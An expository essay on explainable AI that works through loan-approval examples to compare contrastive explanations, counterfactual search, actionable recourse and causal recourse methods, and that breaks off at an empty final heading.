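# Using explanations of AI models to advise action and to find faults

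## What the two uses ask of an explanation

Explainable AI is research into why an AI model produced a particular output, when the model's calculations are too many for anyone to follow. People want such explanations so that they can trust a system or comply with the law, but also for two more practical reasons. Someone who has received an unwanted decision wants to know what to change to get a different one, and a developer who sees a model misbehave wants to find out what is wrong with it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) observe in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* that researchers assume users will act on explanations, but that earlier work does not clearly connect the information in an explanation to what users then do. From interviews with 14 people in education and medicine, they catalogued 60 different actions, based on 12 categories of information.

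A model here is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns an output. A lending model's features might be the applicant's income and savings, while an image classifier's are the brightness values of the pixels. Developers usually choose a general form with many adjustable numbers instead of writing the function by hand, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A deep neural network can have billions of these numbers, so reading them doesn't help anyone see why a particular input led to a particular output.

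Suppose a lender uses a model that adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves the loan if the total is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 15 scores 50 + 2 × 15 = 80, so the lender refuses her. Real lending models are rarely this simple, but a reader can check every claim about this one by hand.

In the developer's case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". When the shovel in the same picture was red or blue, the classifier got the label right. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), takes the example from a collection by Hendrycks and colleagues.

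### Why this rather than that

The applicant asks why the lender refused her, and the developer asks why the label was "banana", but neither question states the alternative the asker has in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings was that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy answered that he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate.

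A lending model with two outputs has only one possible foil, so nobody needs to state it. A classifier with hundreds of labels has many, and a good explanation depends on which one the questioner has in mind. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, imagine someone asking why a classifier labelled a picture "indigo bunting", a blue songbird. Pointing to the blue colour is a good answer if the foil is a chickadee, but if the questioner expected a pair of denim trousers, it would be better to point to the wings and beak. Similarly, the yellow of the shovel may explain why the developer's classifier returned "banana" rather than "dragonfly", but it would hardly explain why it returned "banana" rather than "lemon".

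Unstated foils cause trouble in feature attribution, a standard form of explanation that gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the scores make a heat map over the pixels. Buijsman notes that two well-known attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, do not let the user choose a foil and often use the model's average output instead. The scores depend on the foil, as the loan rule shows. Compared with an applicant who has no income or savings, the refused applicant gets 50 points from income and 30 from savings. Compared with an average applicant who has an income of 60 and savings of 20, she loses 10 points on each. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but neither alone shows her that an extra thousand dollars of savings raises her score twice as much as an extra thousand of income.

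### Woodward's condition

She does not know how the output depends on the inputs, and the philosopher James Woodward made that kind of dependence central to explanation in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). His account starts from an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and so that the change can affect the outcome only through that variable. To explain why an outcome Y has the value y, one needs a statement that some variable X has the value x, and a generalization, G, that links changes in X to changes in Y. Both must be at least roughly true. G must yield y when someone sets X to x, and it must correctly yield a different outcome for at least one other setting of X. An explanation therefore lets people work out how the output would change if someone set an input differently.

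Buijsman applies this to models almost unchanged. The generalization has to agree with the model, within a chosen margin of error, on the actual input and on at least one other input for which the model gives a different output. The claim is easy to test, since anyone with access to the model can change one input value, keep the others fixed and run it again.

The causes in such an explanation are causes of the model's output, and aren't necessarily causes of anything else. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way around. But if a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of the shadow does explain the program's answer. Entering a longer shadow makes the program return a greater height, but doesn't change the height of the actual pole.

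Woodward's condition is easy to satisfy, because one contrasting case is enough. "If your income had been 70, the lender would have approved the loan" gives such a case, and it is true because 70 + 30 = 100. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. But the applicant cannot tell from it whether an income of 65 would have been enough (it would not), whether an income of 60 with savings of 20 would have been enough (it would), or whether her savings count at all. She could work out all of this from the rule itself.

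White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, illustrate this objection with Mr Jones, whose application fails at an income of $32,000 and would have succeeded at $35,000. For all he knows, the model does not respond to any rise in income that stops short of exactly $35,000, or $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez conclude that a satisfactory explanation needs the equation as well as the case. Buijsman goes further and doubts that a bare counterfactual explains anything unless it suggests a generalization to the listener. When a baseball breaks a window, "The window would have survived a slower ball" sounds like an explanation because everyone can infer the general rule that faster balls are more likely to break glass. "The window would have survived if the Earth had had a different mass" can be just as true, since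 strong enough gravity would make the ball drop short, but it doesn't help most people understand why the window broke.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, which Buijsman cites, participants who saw two counterfactual cases with each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation, either at identifying the factor that mattered or at predicting what the system would do. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at prediction, possibly because each rule covered only a single decision. The study is therefore clearer evidence against giving cases alone than for giving rules. *Explainable AI and causal understanding* (2023) is more favourable to counterfactual explanations, arguing from the same account of causes that they can deliver causal understanding, though within limits.

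Beyond the minimum, explanations differ in depth. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) recounts how Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock tie depth to the range over which an explanation's generalization keeps holding. Range alone is not enough, because a table listing every possible input beside its output would hold everywhere without helping anyone. Buijsman addresses this by preferring more abstract variables, up to a point. "The picture is mostly yellow" explains the banana label better than "these particular pixels are yellow", presumably because the classifier would make the same mistake if the yellow were somewhere else in the frame.

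### What advice needs

Woodward's condition doesn't specify which variable X should be, and the applicant and the developer need different ones. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by the point at which the person asking could intervene. The applicant can change her own circumstances but not the lender's model, so advice for her has to name a change that she can make and that will work.

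A true counterfactual can fail on either count. An applicant who is told that the lender would have approved her had she been ten years younger learns something about the model, and perhaps gains a reason to contest the decision (to demand that the lender review or revoke it), but she gets no advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, accepted that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one. Helpfulness also depends on whether the person can alter the variable and how likely the change is in real life.

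It is harder to establish whether the change will work. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) imagines a bank where customers with very large savings take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model could use boxes to predict approvals without error for the customers in its data. Yet advising someone to rent a box to get a loan would be absurd, because the box is a sign of the savings and does nothing to produce them. Giving good advice therefore requires knowing something about the world the features come from, as well as knowing the model.

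Beckers adds that advice should also name what the person must keep unchanged. Suppose the applicant hears that an income of 70 is enough. She finds a better-paid job, reaches 70, and spends 5 of her savings on the move. Her score is now 70 + 2 × 10 = 90, and the lender refuses her again. The advice was correct only if her savings stayed at 15. To avoid this, she does not need the whole function, but she does need more than one point on it. She needs to know how much each feature affects her score near her current position, and how far short she would fall if the plan only half succeeded.

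### What debugging needs

A developer can intervene almost anywhere, on the training data, the training procedure or the network itself. Developers wanted explanations to help with this work before today's machine learning methods existed. Expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists, offered explanations as a debugging aid. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes how MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, could print in English the rule it was applying. Its designers later let users ask WHY it was requesting a piece of information and HOW it had reached a conclusion. A designer could follow the chain of rules back to an invalid inference, but a trained network has no such rules to follow.

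*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps in finding and repairing faults in ordinary software. The first is testing, which comes before debugging proper and detects that the system does not do what it should. The developer then locates the fault by finding the erroneous lines of code or the broken component. Next, the developer explains how the fault produces the failure from the given input. Last, the developer repairs the fault, reruns the test that failed, and checks that the repair has not caused new failures elsewhere.

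In the dragonfly example, looking at the label was enough to detect the error. Recolouring the shovel shows that yellow makes the difference, but this is a fact about the input and does not identify the fault, meaning the defect that produces the wrong behaviour. The fault might lie in the training photographs, if bananas were almost the only yellow things in them, or in something the network learned for another reason. The counterfactual about the shovel is true in both cases, but they need different repairs.

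A feature attribution can help at the start of this work even where it does not meet Woodward's condition. Buijsman points out that if a heat map for the label "tank" highlights the sky, the developer knows that something is wrong without knowing why the sky matters. Naming the fault is a stronger claim, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that it should be falsifiable. It should predict what will happen when someone intervenes on the suspected part, with clear criteria for success and failure. They judge that many current accounts of what goes on inside networks do not meet this standard. They also hold that benchmark scores can reveal when a model fails but do not explain why, whereas the philosopher Krishnan, whose case Buijsman reviews, argues that for many purposes the explanation is unnecessary.

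One medical model illustrates all four steps, though its fault was detected in an unusual way. Weld and Bansal retell the case from work by Caruana and colleagues, who had trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It was highly accurate on the test data, so ordinary testing had not revealed a problem. But the model's form allowed people to read off the effect of each feature separately, and they saw that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which no physician would believe. The researchers went back to the data and concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they typically received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model had no feature for treatment, so asthma stood in for it, and a patient with untreated asthma would have got a dangerously low estimate. An expert could set the asthma term to zero, which would remove the false reassurance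 but not fill the gap in the data. The alternative was to add a feature recording whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retrain. Weld and Bansal expect that asthma by itself would then raise the predicted risk.

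## Finding the smallest input change that flips a decision

The refused applicant had an income of 50 and savings of 15. She would have got her loan with any values for which income plus twice savings came to at least 100, so there are infinitely many true counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* favors the one that changes the input least and keeps every unmentioned feature the same. That explanation describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the output is different.

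### The search

Training adjusts a model's numbers to fit a fixed set of examples. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's numbers fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term measures the gap between these two outputs, and d is the distance between the altered input and the actual one. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the gap counts relative to the distance.

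The search starts from a random x′. An optimizer of the kind used to train neural networks then adjusts x′ step by step to lower the sum. If the output is still too far from the target when the optimizer converges, the search raises λ and runs the optimizer again.

For the loan rule, let f be the score, let y′ be 100, and let d be the square of the straight-line distance. With λ at 1, the sum is smallest when income rises by 3.3 and savings by 6.7. The score is then only 96.7, because closing the rest of the gap would add more to d than it would take off the other term. With λ at 10, the changes are 3.9 and 7.8, and the score is 99.6. As λ grows, the answer approaches a rise of 4 in income and 8 in savings but never reaches it, so a lender using this method would have to round up.

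The sum for the loan rule has only one lowest point, and the optimizer finds it from any start. The sum for a neural network can have many local minima, points lower than everything close to them, and the optimizer may settle in one where the decision has not flipped. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starts and keep the best result, but this doesn't remove the problem. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, compared ten methods on small neural networks. Nine always returned an input that got the wanted output, but the 2017 search did so only 84.6% of the time on average.

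### What counts as small

The smallest change by straight-line distance is a rise of 4 in income and 8 in savings. Its distance is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9, compared with 10 for raising savings alone by 10. If the search instead adds up the changes, the mixed change totals 12 and the savings-only change is still 10, so the advice becomes to save 10 more and leave income unchanged.

The two measures treat a large change to one feature differently. Squaring makes each further thousand on the same feature add more to the total than the last, so spreading the change across features keeps the total smaller. Simple addition counts every thousand equally, and since a thousand of savings adds two points to the score and a thousand of income only one, the smallest total comes from changing savings alone. Wachter and colleagues want this tendency to alter few features, called sparsity, because a short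 list of changes is easier to communicate and understand.

Neither measure accounts for how much people's incomes and savings usually vary. A rise of 10 may be ordinary for one feature but unusual for another. The 2017 proposal therefore divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Suppose this deviation is 20 for income and 5 for savings among the lender's customers. Saving 10 more counts as two units of change and earning 20 more counts as one, so the advice switches to income, even though the lender's model is the same under all three measures.

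The effect is just as strong with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict an average grade. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4, far above any real one, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages cover a narrow range, so even an unrealistic change to one is small compared with a change in exam scores. The scaled sum gave an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade-point average unchanged.

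### Ruling out changes nobody could make

The search needs limits on the values it can propose, as well as a measure of distance. The law-school data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but the first version of the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then keeping the closer result. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept each feature within the range found in the training data.

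Limiting features one at a time still allows combinations that no one has, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Some methods that Leofante and colleagues tested avoid this by using real people from the training data as the altered inputs, while others prefer inputs that resemble the data. These plausibility requirements keep the advice realistic. They also keep the search away from inputs unlike any in the training data, where the model's output means little. Without them, a search on images can find changes that make the classifier mislabel the image but are too slight for anyone to notice.

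A plausible input may still be out of reach. Being 40 is plausible, for example, but a 30-year-old applicant cannot reach that age before reapplying next month. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) lists the kinds of rule that separate an actionable change, which the person can bring about, from a mere difference between two inputs. Some rules concern a single feature: the number of dependants must stay the same, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of bank accounts must be a whole number. Other rules link features. If a model records "married" and "single" separately, switching one on must switch the other off. A person without a job must have zero working hours, and adding several years of account history must also make the applicant several years older. The 2017 search treats features as independent, even where a change in one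 would cause a change in another.

The closest change may still be the wrong one for a particular person, so *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several different counterfactuals. These can come from the local minima that the optimizer finds from different random starts.

### Searching over allowed actions

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) study recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision in future through an action open to them. They focus on linear classifiers, which, like the loan rule, multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. They look for the easiest action that flips the decision, considering only actions the person could take.

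Their method is an integer programme, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For every feature the person can change, someone lists the allowed new values and scores how difficult each change would be. Each listed value has a variable that is 1 if the value is chosen and 0 if not. Exactly one option must be chosen per feature, and "no change" counts as an option. The chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must add up to at least the shortfall, which is 20 points for the applicant. A standard solver then either finds a combination that is guaranteed to be the easiest or proves that no listed action works. It can rule out large groups of combinations at once without missing the best one. In the experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

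The 2017 search cannot prove that no suitable change exists. Ustun and colleagues point out that there may still be one when the search fails. Part of their reason is mistaken, since they describe the search as considering only people in the training data, when it can propose any input. But their conclusion is right, because the optimizer can get stuck in a local minimum and miss a suitable change elsewhere in the input space.

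They measure how hard a change is in percentiles. If moving from one income to another takes a person past a quarter of the population, the shift is 0.25, and the difficulty of an action is the largest shift it requires in any feature. They applied this to 30,000 credit card customers, training several models to predict who would default on the next payment. The models differed in how strongly the training procedure pushed weights towards zero, and hence in how many features they used. Accuracy hardly changed, but while every refused person had some way to be approved under the weakest push, stronger ones left some people with none and raised the median difficulty for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39.

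The audit also traced the cause to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which someone who has defaulted can never change. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

In a second experiment, they imitated a lender with little data on young people by leaving everyone under 35 out of the training set. They set this model and an ordinary one to approve a tenth of applicants each. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.66 under the model trained without them and 0.14 under the ordinary one. The experiment also shows how much depends on the list of allowed actions. The list included changes to every feature except age and number of dependants, so the solver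 could work correctly and still give bad advice. Its suggestions to a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

### Proving that no change will work

A prediction without recourse is an unwanted output that a person cannot change through any allowed action. Kothari and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no features, which record whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of 150 past borrowers, 42 are "yes" on both, and 27 of those failed to repay, so the most accurate classifier refuses all 42. The other 15 repaid, but they are refused too and cannot change either feature to get a different decision.

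To prove this for realistic models, Kothari and colleagues build a reachable set, which contains every input that a person can get to through allowed actions. A solver finds the smallest allowed action, and the method adds the resulting input to the set. It then excludes that action and runs the solver again, repeating until no actions remain. Where no rule links two groups of features, the method can list the possibilities for each group separately and then combine them, which greatly reduces the computation.

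Then someone runs the model on every input in the set. If the model approves any of them, this proves that the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, this proves that she has none, but only if the set is complete. When the solver runs out of time before completing the set and the model has refused every input found so far, the method gives no verdict. The check needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any type of model, and the developer can reuse the same reachable sets after training a new one.

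Sometimes we can show that an applicant has recourse without running the model on their reachable set. Suppose 5% of all past borrowers who repaid fall within that set, and the model wrongly refuses only 3% of all past borrowers who repaid. If the model refused every input in the set, it would wrongly refuse at least 5% of these borrowers. It must therefore approve at least one input in the set, so the applicant has recourse.

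Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on consumer credit data. On a dataset of home-equity loans from the credit-scoring company FICO, 22.2% of the people refused by a logistic regression, a common linear classifier, had no recourse. The figure was 22.3% for XGBoost and 31.3% for a random forest, two methods that combine many decision trees. The two tree-based models were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer applicants without recourse by choosing XGBoost. But on a larger dataset of about 120,000 people, 16.5% of those refused by XGBoost had no recourse, compared with only 0.2% for the random forest. No type of model reliably avoids leaving people without recourse, so a lender has to check the particular model it plans to use.

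Common tools for generating advice handled these cases badly. DiCE, which produces diverse counterfactuals for any model, proposed impossible changes for 42.1% of the people XGBoost refused on the FICO data. It found no changes for another 42.7%, although about half of them had recourse. The integer-programming tool of Ustun and colleagues proposed impossible changes for 41.1% of those the logistic regression refused. In these tests, both tools could enforce rules about single features but not rules that tie features together. With only simple rules enforced, about 99% of the people the logistic regression refused appeared to have recourse, but only 77.8% did.

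The proofs cover only features with separate, countable values, so Kothari and colleagues first cut continuous features such as income into bands. The proofs also use only rules that hold for everybody, so a proof that someone has no recourse is hard to dispute, but a finding that she has recourse may rest on an action she personally could never take. A fixed prediction isn't always a defect. A platform that filters out harmful posts doesn't want their writers to find a small change that gets the posts through.

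Checking one person at a time also leaves out people who have not applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for whole ranges of inputs in which nobody has recourse. Suppose no applicant can add more than 10 to their income or 5 to their savings. Under the loan rule, an applicant can then gain at most 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 points. Applicants with incomes up to 40 and savings up to 19 score at most 40 + 2 × 19 = 78, so none of them can exceed 98, which is too low for approval. This holds for everyone in the range, including people who are not in any dataset.

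Lawless and colleagues automate this reasoning for linear classifiers. Their method searches for the largest such range and its proof, using Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear inequalities cannot all hold at once, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results produces a contradiction. The sum that stops at 98 when the loan requires 100 is a contradiction of this kind. An auditor needs the classifier and a description of the population but no personal data, which matters in medicine and criminal justice, where the scoring rule is often public but the records are not. Lawless and colleagues cite a British model for allocating donor livers that, by their account, excluded all young patients, however ill they were.

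### Who chooses among the true answers

Where recourse exists, it usually takes more than one form, and critics can fairly object that calling one of them "the smallest change" hides a choice of how to measure change. Earning 20 more, saving 10 more, and earning 4 more while saving 8 more are each the smallest change under some measure. The applicant hears only the one that fits the chosen measure, and a lender may have its own reasons for preferring one answer to another.

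In the law-school network, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so a white student who saw only her own explanation would have found no sign that race mattered, even though the same network scored both groups. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual can prove that a feature made a difference, but a feature's absence from it does not prove that the feature was irrelevant.

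Their remedy is to give several counterfactuals, chosen to suit the person's circumstances, but they leave the criteria for choosing to later work. Ustun and colleagues generate the list systematically. Their programme finds the smallest change that flips the decision, forbids that combination of features, and searches again. The resulting list, which they call a flipset, contains the smallest change for each combination that works. Two features allow at most three combinations, but sixteen allow up to 65,535. That is too many for a person to read through, so someone still has to shorten the list.

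*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) treats selection as a normal part of explaining. People who answer a why-question mention a few of the many causes, and the listener can ask for others if those were not the ones she wanted. The paper concludes that explainable AI should develop interactive methods that let the person affected respond. Selection is more of a problem for someone who wants to understand the model than for someone who wants a loan. An applicant does not need a full list of the changes that would get her approved, as long as the list she receives includes one she can make, and she knows better than the lender which changes those are.

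In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), before the search starts, the applicant marks the features she cannot change, which become hard constraints. She then ranks or scores the rest by difficulty, and her scores become weights on each change. Suppose she finds it three times as hard to save a thousand as to earn one. Saving 10 thousand more then counts as 30 and earning 20 thousand more counts as 20, so the search recommends the higher income. If saving were less than twice as hard as earning, it would recommend saving.

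When people can change fewer features, a search is much less likely to find a change that flips the decision. Budde and colleagues tested this on artificial loan data modelled on a German credit dataset, in which people could change at most four features: income, savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. They simulated preferences by picking at random which of these features each person could change. They then searched exhaustively for a change that flipped the decision and left the person's profile at least as typical of the data as before. The search found one for 95.9% of people when they could change all four features, 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22% with one.

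A faster method, a neural network trained to produce recommendations directly, kept more of its success rate, but did so by recommending less typical profiles. With one changeable feature, it still flipped the decision for 83.6% of people, but only about a quarter ended up with a profile at least as typical as their own. The exact percentages depend on the artificial data and the random preferences, but the exhaustive search can't do better with fewer options on any data, because removing options never creates a new solution. Difficulty scores worsened results less than hard constraints did, but the search still sometimes recommended a change that the person had rated among the hardest.

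### When some of the input is missing

All these methods start from the person's actual input, but part of it is sometimes unknown. Suppose the applicant leaves the box for savings empty and the lender fills in 20, the average for its customers. Her estimated score is 50 + 2 × 20 = 90, and the lender tells her to save 5 more. She does, but this only raises her real savings from 15 to 20 and her real score to 90, so the lender refuses her again. The search found a genuine counterfactual, with savings of 25, but the instruction to add 5 was wrong because the lender calculated it from the estimated 20 instead of her real 15.

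Leofante and colleagues measured how often a recommended change works when some input values are missing. They took four datasets, on wine quality, diabetes, concrete and the output of a power plant, deleted one to three values from each test case, filled the gaps with standard estimates, and applied the recommended change to the true input. With one value missing, the median success rate was 71.3% for ordinary methods and 85.6% for robust ones, which leave a margin for later changes to the model. With three missing, the rates were 58.9% and 70.3%. A method called ARMIN, which searches for a change that works under several different estimates of the missing value, did about as well as the robust methods, but its altered inputs were the least plausible. The researchers are thinking more of machinery than of lending. If a humidity sensor at a power plant fails, the operator still knows that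 output is too low and wants to raise it. They doubt that a counterfactual makes sense for an incomplete loan application that the model cannot score at all.

A lender could ask for the missing value, but each request takes the applicant's time or reduces her privacy, so it matters which value the lender asks for. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, choose the next feature by how much recourse it is likely to open up relative to the burden of providing it. A feature that looks useless on its own can become important once another is known. For example, knowing whether an applicant was ill last year may not help the lender judge her reliability until it learns that she missed some payments, which an illness could excuse. Their mathematical argument assumes that the model relies on the features that are informative about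 the outcome, which a real model may not do. They report that, on seven datasets, their method collected far fewer features than existing methods, with similar accuracy and more usable advice. They also use past cases to estimate how likely advice based on partial information is to hold, so that an applicant can decide whether to act on it now or provide more information first.

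## From a changed input to an action in the world

The refused applicant would have got her loan with an income of 70 and savings still at 15. To reach exactly that input, she would have to earn 20 more without saving any of it. Most people who earn more also save more, so if she finds a better-paid job, her savings will probably not stay at 15. A change in her life may alter several of the numbers on the form, even though the search changed only her income.

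The feature rules of Kothari and colleagues cover the simplest cases, where one change exactly determines another. For example, an applicant whose account history grows by a year also gets a year older. Income and savings are less tightly linked, so good advice needs an estimate of how much one affects the other.

### Writing down what causes what

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes. An equation can also include a background term for all the causes that the model leaves out. For the applicant, two equations will do, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

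income = 50

savings = 0.3 × income + personal term

The personal term covers whatever makes people with the same income save different amounts, such as an inheritance or a costly illness. Her personal term is zero because 0.3 × 50 already equals her savings of 15. Unlike equations in algebra, these equations have a direction, so changing income changes savings, but changing savings doesn't change income. A causal graph, here a single arrow from income to savings, shows the direction but not the 0.3.

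To represent an intervention, we replace the equation for the variable that someone sets with the chosen value and keep the other equations. If the applicant sets her savings to 25, her income remains 50 and her score is 50 + 2 × 25 = 100. If she raises her income instead, the savings equation still holds, so her score is income + 2 × 0.3 × income, or 1.6 times her income. It reaches 100 at an income of 62.5, when her savings are 18.75. She therefore needs to earn only 12.5 more, compared with the 20 more she would need if her savings stayed fixed. If she did earn 20 more, her savings would rise to 21 and her score to 112.

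Counting the causal effect can also change which action looks easiest. Suppose she finds saving a thousand one and a half times as hard as earning a thousand. Saving 10 thousand more is then as hard as earning 15 thousand more. Without the causal effect, she would need to earn 20 thousand more, so saving looks easier. Counting the effect lowers that to 12.5 thousand, so the advice switches from savings to income.

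### Recourse through minimal interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method, using a loan example much like the one above. For any action, the method computes the input that the person would have afterwards. It does so in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction works out the person's background terms from her actual features.
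2. Action replaces the equations of the variables she sets.
3. Prediction solves the new equations in causal order, keeping the background terms from the first step.

Abduction made no difference to the first applicant because her personal term was zero. It matters for a second applicant, who also has an income of 50 but savings of only 10. Her personal term is −5 and her score is 70. Without abduction, a lender might assume that she saves as much as other people do and recommend an income of 62.5. Her savings would then be 13.75 and her score 90, so the lender would refuse her again. With the term included, the calculation is 70 + 1.6 × rise = 100, so she needs to earn 18.75 more.

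The optimization then looks for the smallest action the person can take that leads to the wanted decision. The 2017 search minimized the distance between two inputs, but this one counts only what the person deliberately changes. The extra 3.75 that the first applicant saves from her higher income therefore adds nothing to the total. This seems fair as long as she is only keeping up a habit she already has.

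Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes only the features mentioned in the nearest counterfactual will in general arrive at that exact input only if those features have no effect on any others. Otherwise she ends up at a different input, where the decision may not be the one she wanted. They also prove that the minimal intervention never takes more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual, provided that the latter is feasible and leads to the decision she wants, because the optimization includes that action among its options.

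The applicant who earns 20 more overshoots, which wastes effort but still gets her the loan. Side effects can also make the advised change fall short. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the nearest counterfactual adds 0.5 to her income. But if she spends half of any rise, the gap between her income and spending grows by only 0.25 and the lender refuses her again. She would need to earn 1 more, and if her spending rose as fast as her income, no pay rise would be enough. She could make the original advice work by freezing her spending, but that is a second action, and the search assumed it took no effort.

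Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset. One 32-year-old man, whom the model classed as a risky customer, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. To follow the nearest counterfactual, he would have had to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the minimal intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. However, the comparison assumes that the causal equations are true, though they came from linear regressions on the same kind of data, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

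The method also has to specify how an action combines with the causes already at work. Suppose the applicant's family gives her 5 towards her savings. If the model sets her savings to 20, it deletes the savings equation, and she needs an income of 60. But she will presumably go on saving 30% of what she earns. If the model adds the gift to the equation instead, an income of 56.25 is enough. Some actions can only be additive, such as an injection of insulin, which raises a patient's level without switching off the body's own regulation of it.

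A causal model also separates features that a person can set from those that change only in response to other features. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. A search that holds the score fixed will miss this effect, while one that can change the score directly may recommend a higher score without any way to get it.

### Explaining a refusal and recommending an action

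"With an income of 70 and savings of 15, the lender would have approved you" is true because of the lender's rule alone. It would still be true if income and savings were unrelated, or if nobody could earn 70. Whether "Earn 12.5 more and the lender will approve you" is true also depends on how the applicant's savings change with income. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the usual explanations contrastive instead of counterfactual, because such explanations compare two inputs without using causal knowledge of the world. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, pairs contrastive explanations with "consequential recommendations", which take the consequences of acting into account. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise distinguishes the two by how much causal knowledge they require.

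A causal model can also improve the explanation itself. Beckers, who gave the example of the safety deposit box, defines two kinds of explanation meant to guide action. One of them, a sufficient explanation, specifies values that guarantee an output and the variables that must be left alone for the guarantee to hold. The remaining variables can take any values.

This is the better guide for someone who expects approval and wants to know what she can safely change. For example, a third applicant has an income of 60 and a personal term of 12, so her savings are 0.3 × 60 + 12 = 30 and her score is 120. She wants to buy a car before applying. Her income and personal term are enough for a loan only if she doesn't spend her savings, so an explanation that lists only those two doesn't help her decide how much to spend on the car. "An income of 60 and savings of 20 are enough, whatever else changes"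 is also a sufficient explanation, and from it she can work out that she can spend 10.

A sufficient explanation can point to a larger change than the refused applicant needs. An income of 100 would guarantee her the loan whatever her savings, but she doesn't need to double her income. She needs what Beckers calls a counterfactual explanation, which compares her actual values with alternative ones that are sufficient for approval. The comparison holds the same variables fixed on both sides and leaves the same variables free from interference. Her income of 50, rather than 62.5, explains the refusal if her personal term stays at zero and her savings continue to follow her income.

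Leaving savings free from interference is different from holding them fixed. To hold her savings at 15 while her income rises, the applicant would have to spend the money she would otherwise have saved, and she would then need an income of 70. The explanation based on 62.5 assumes that she neither does this nor spends her savings on something else. Beckers proves that such distinctions disappear if no feature affects another, so a method that treats features as independent cannot express them.

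Sufficient explanations have another weakness, which Beckers illustrates with a fire in an office building. The fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. If the sprinklers work, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down, but nobody should start a fire to protect a building. Comparing this with having no fire reveals the problem, because without a fire the building would survive even if the sprinklers failed.

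### When nobody knows the equations

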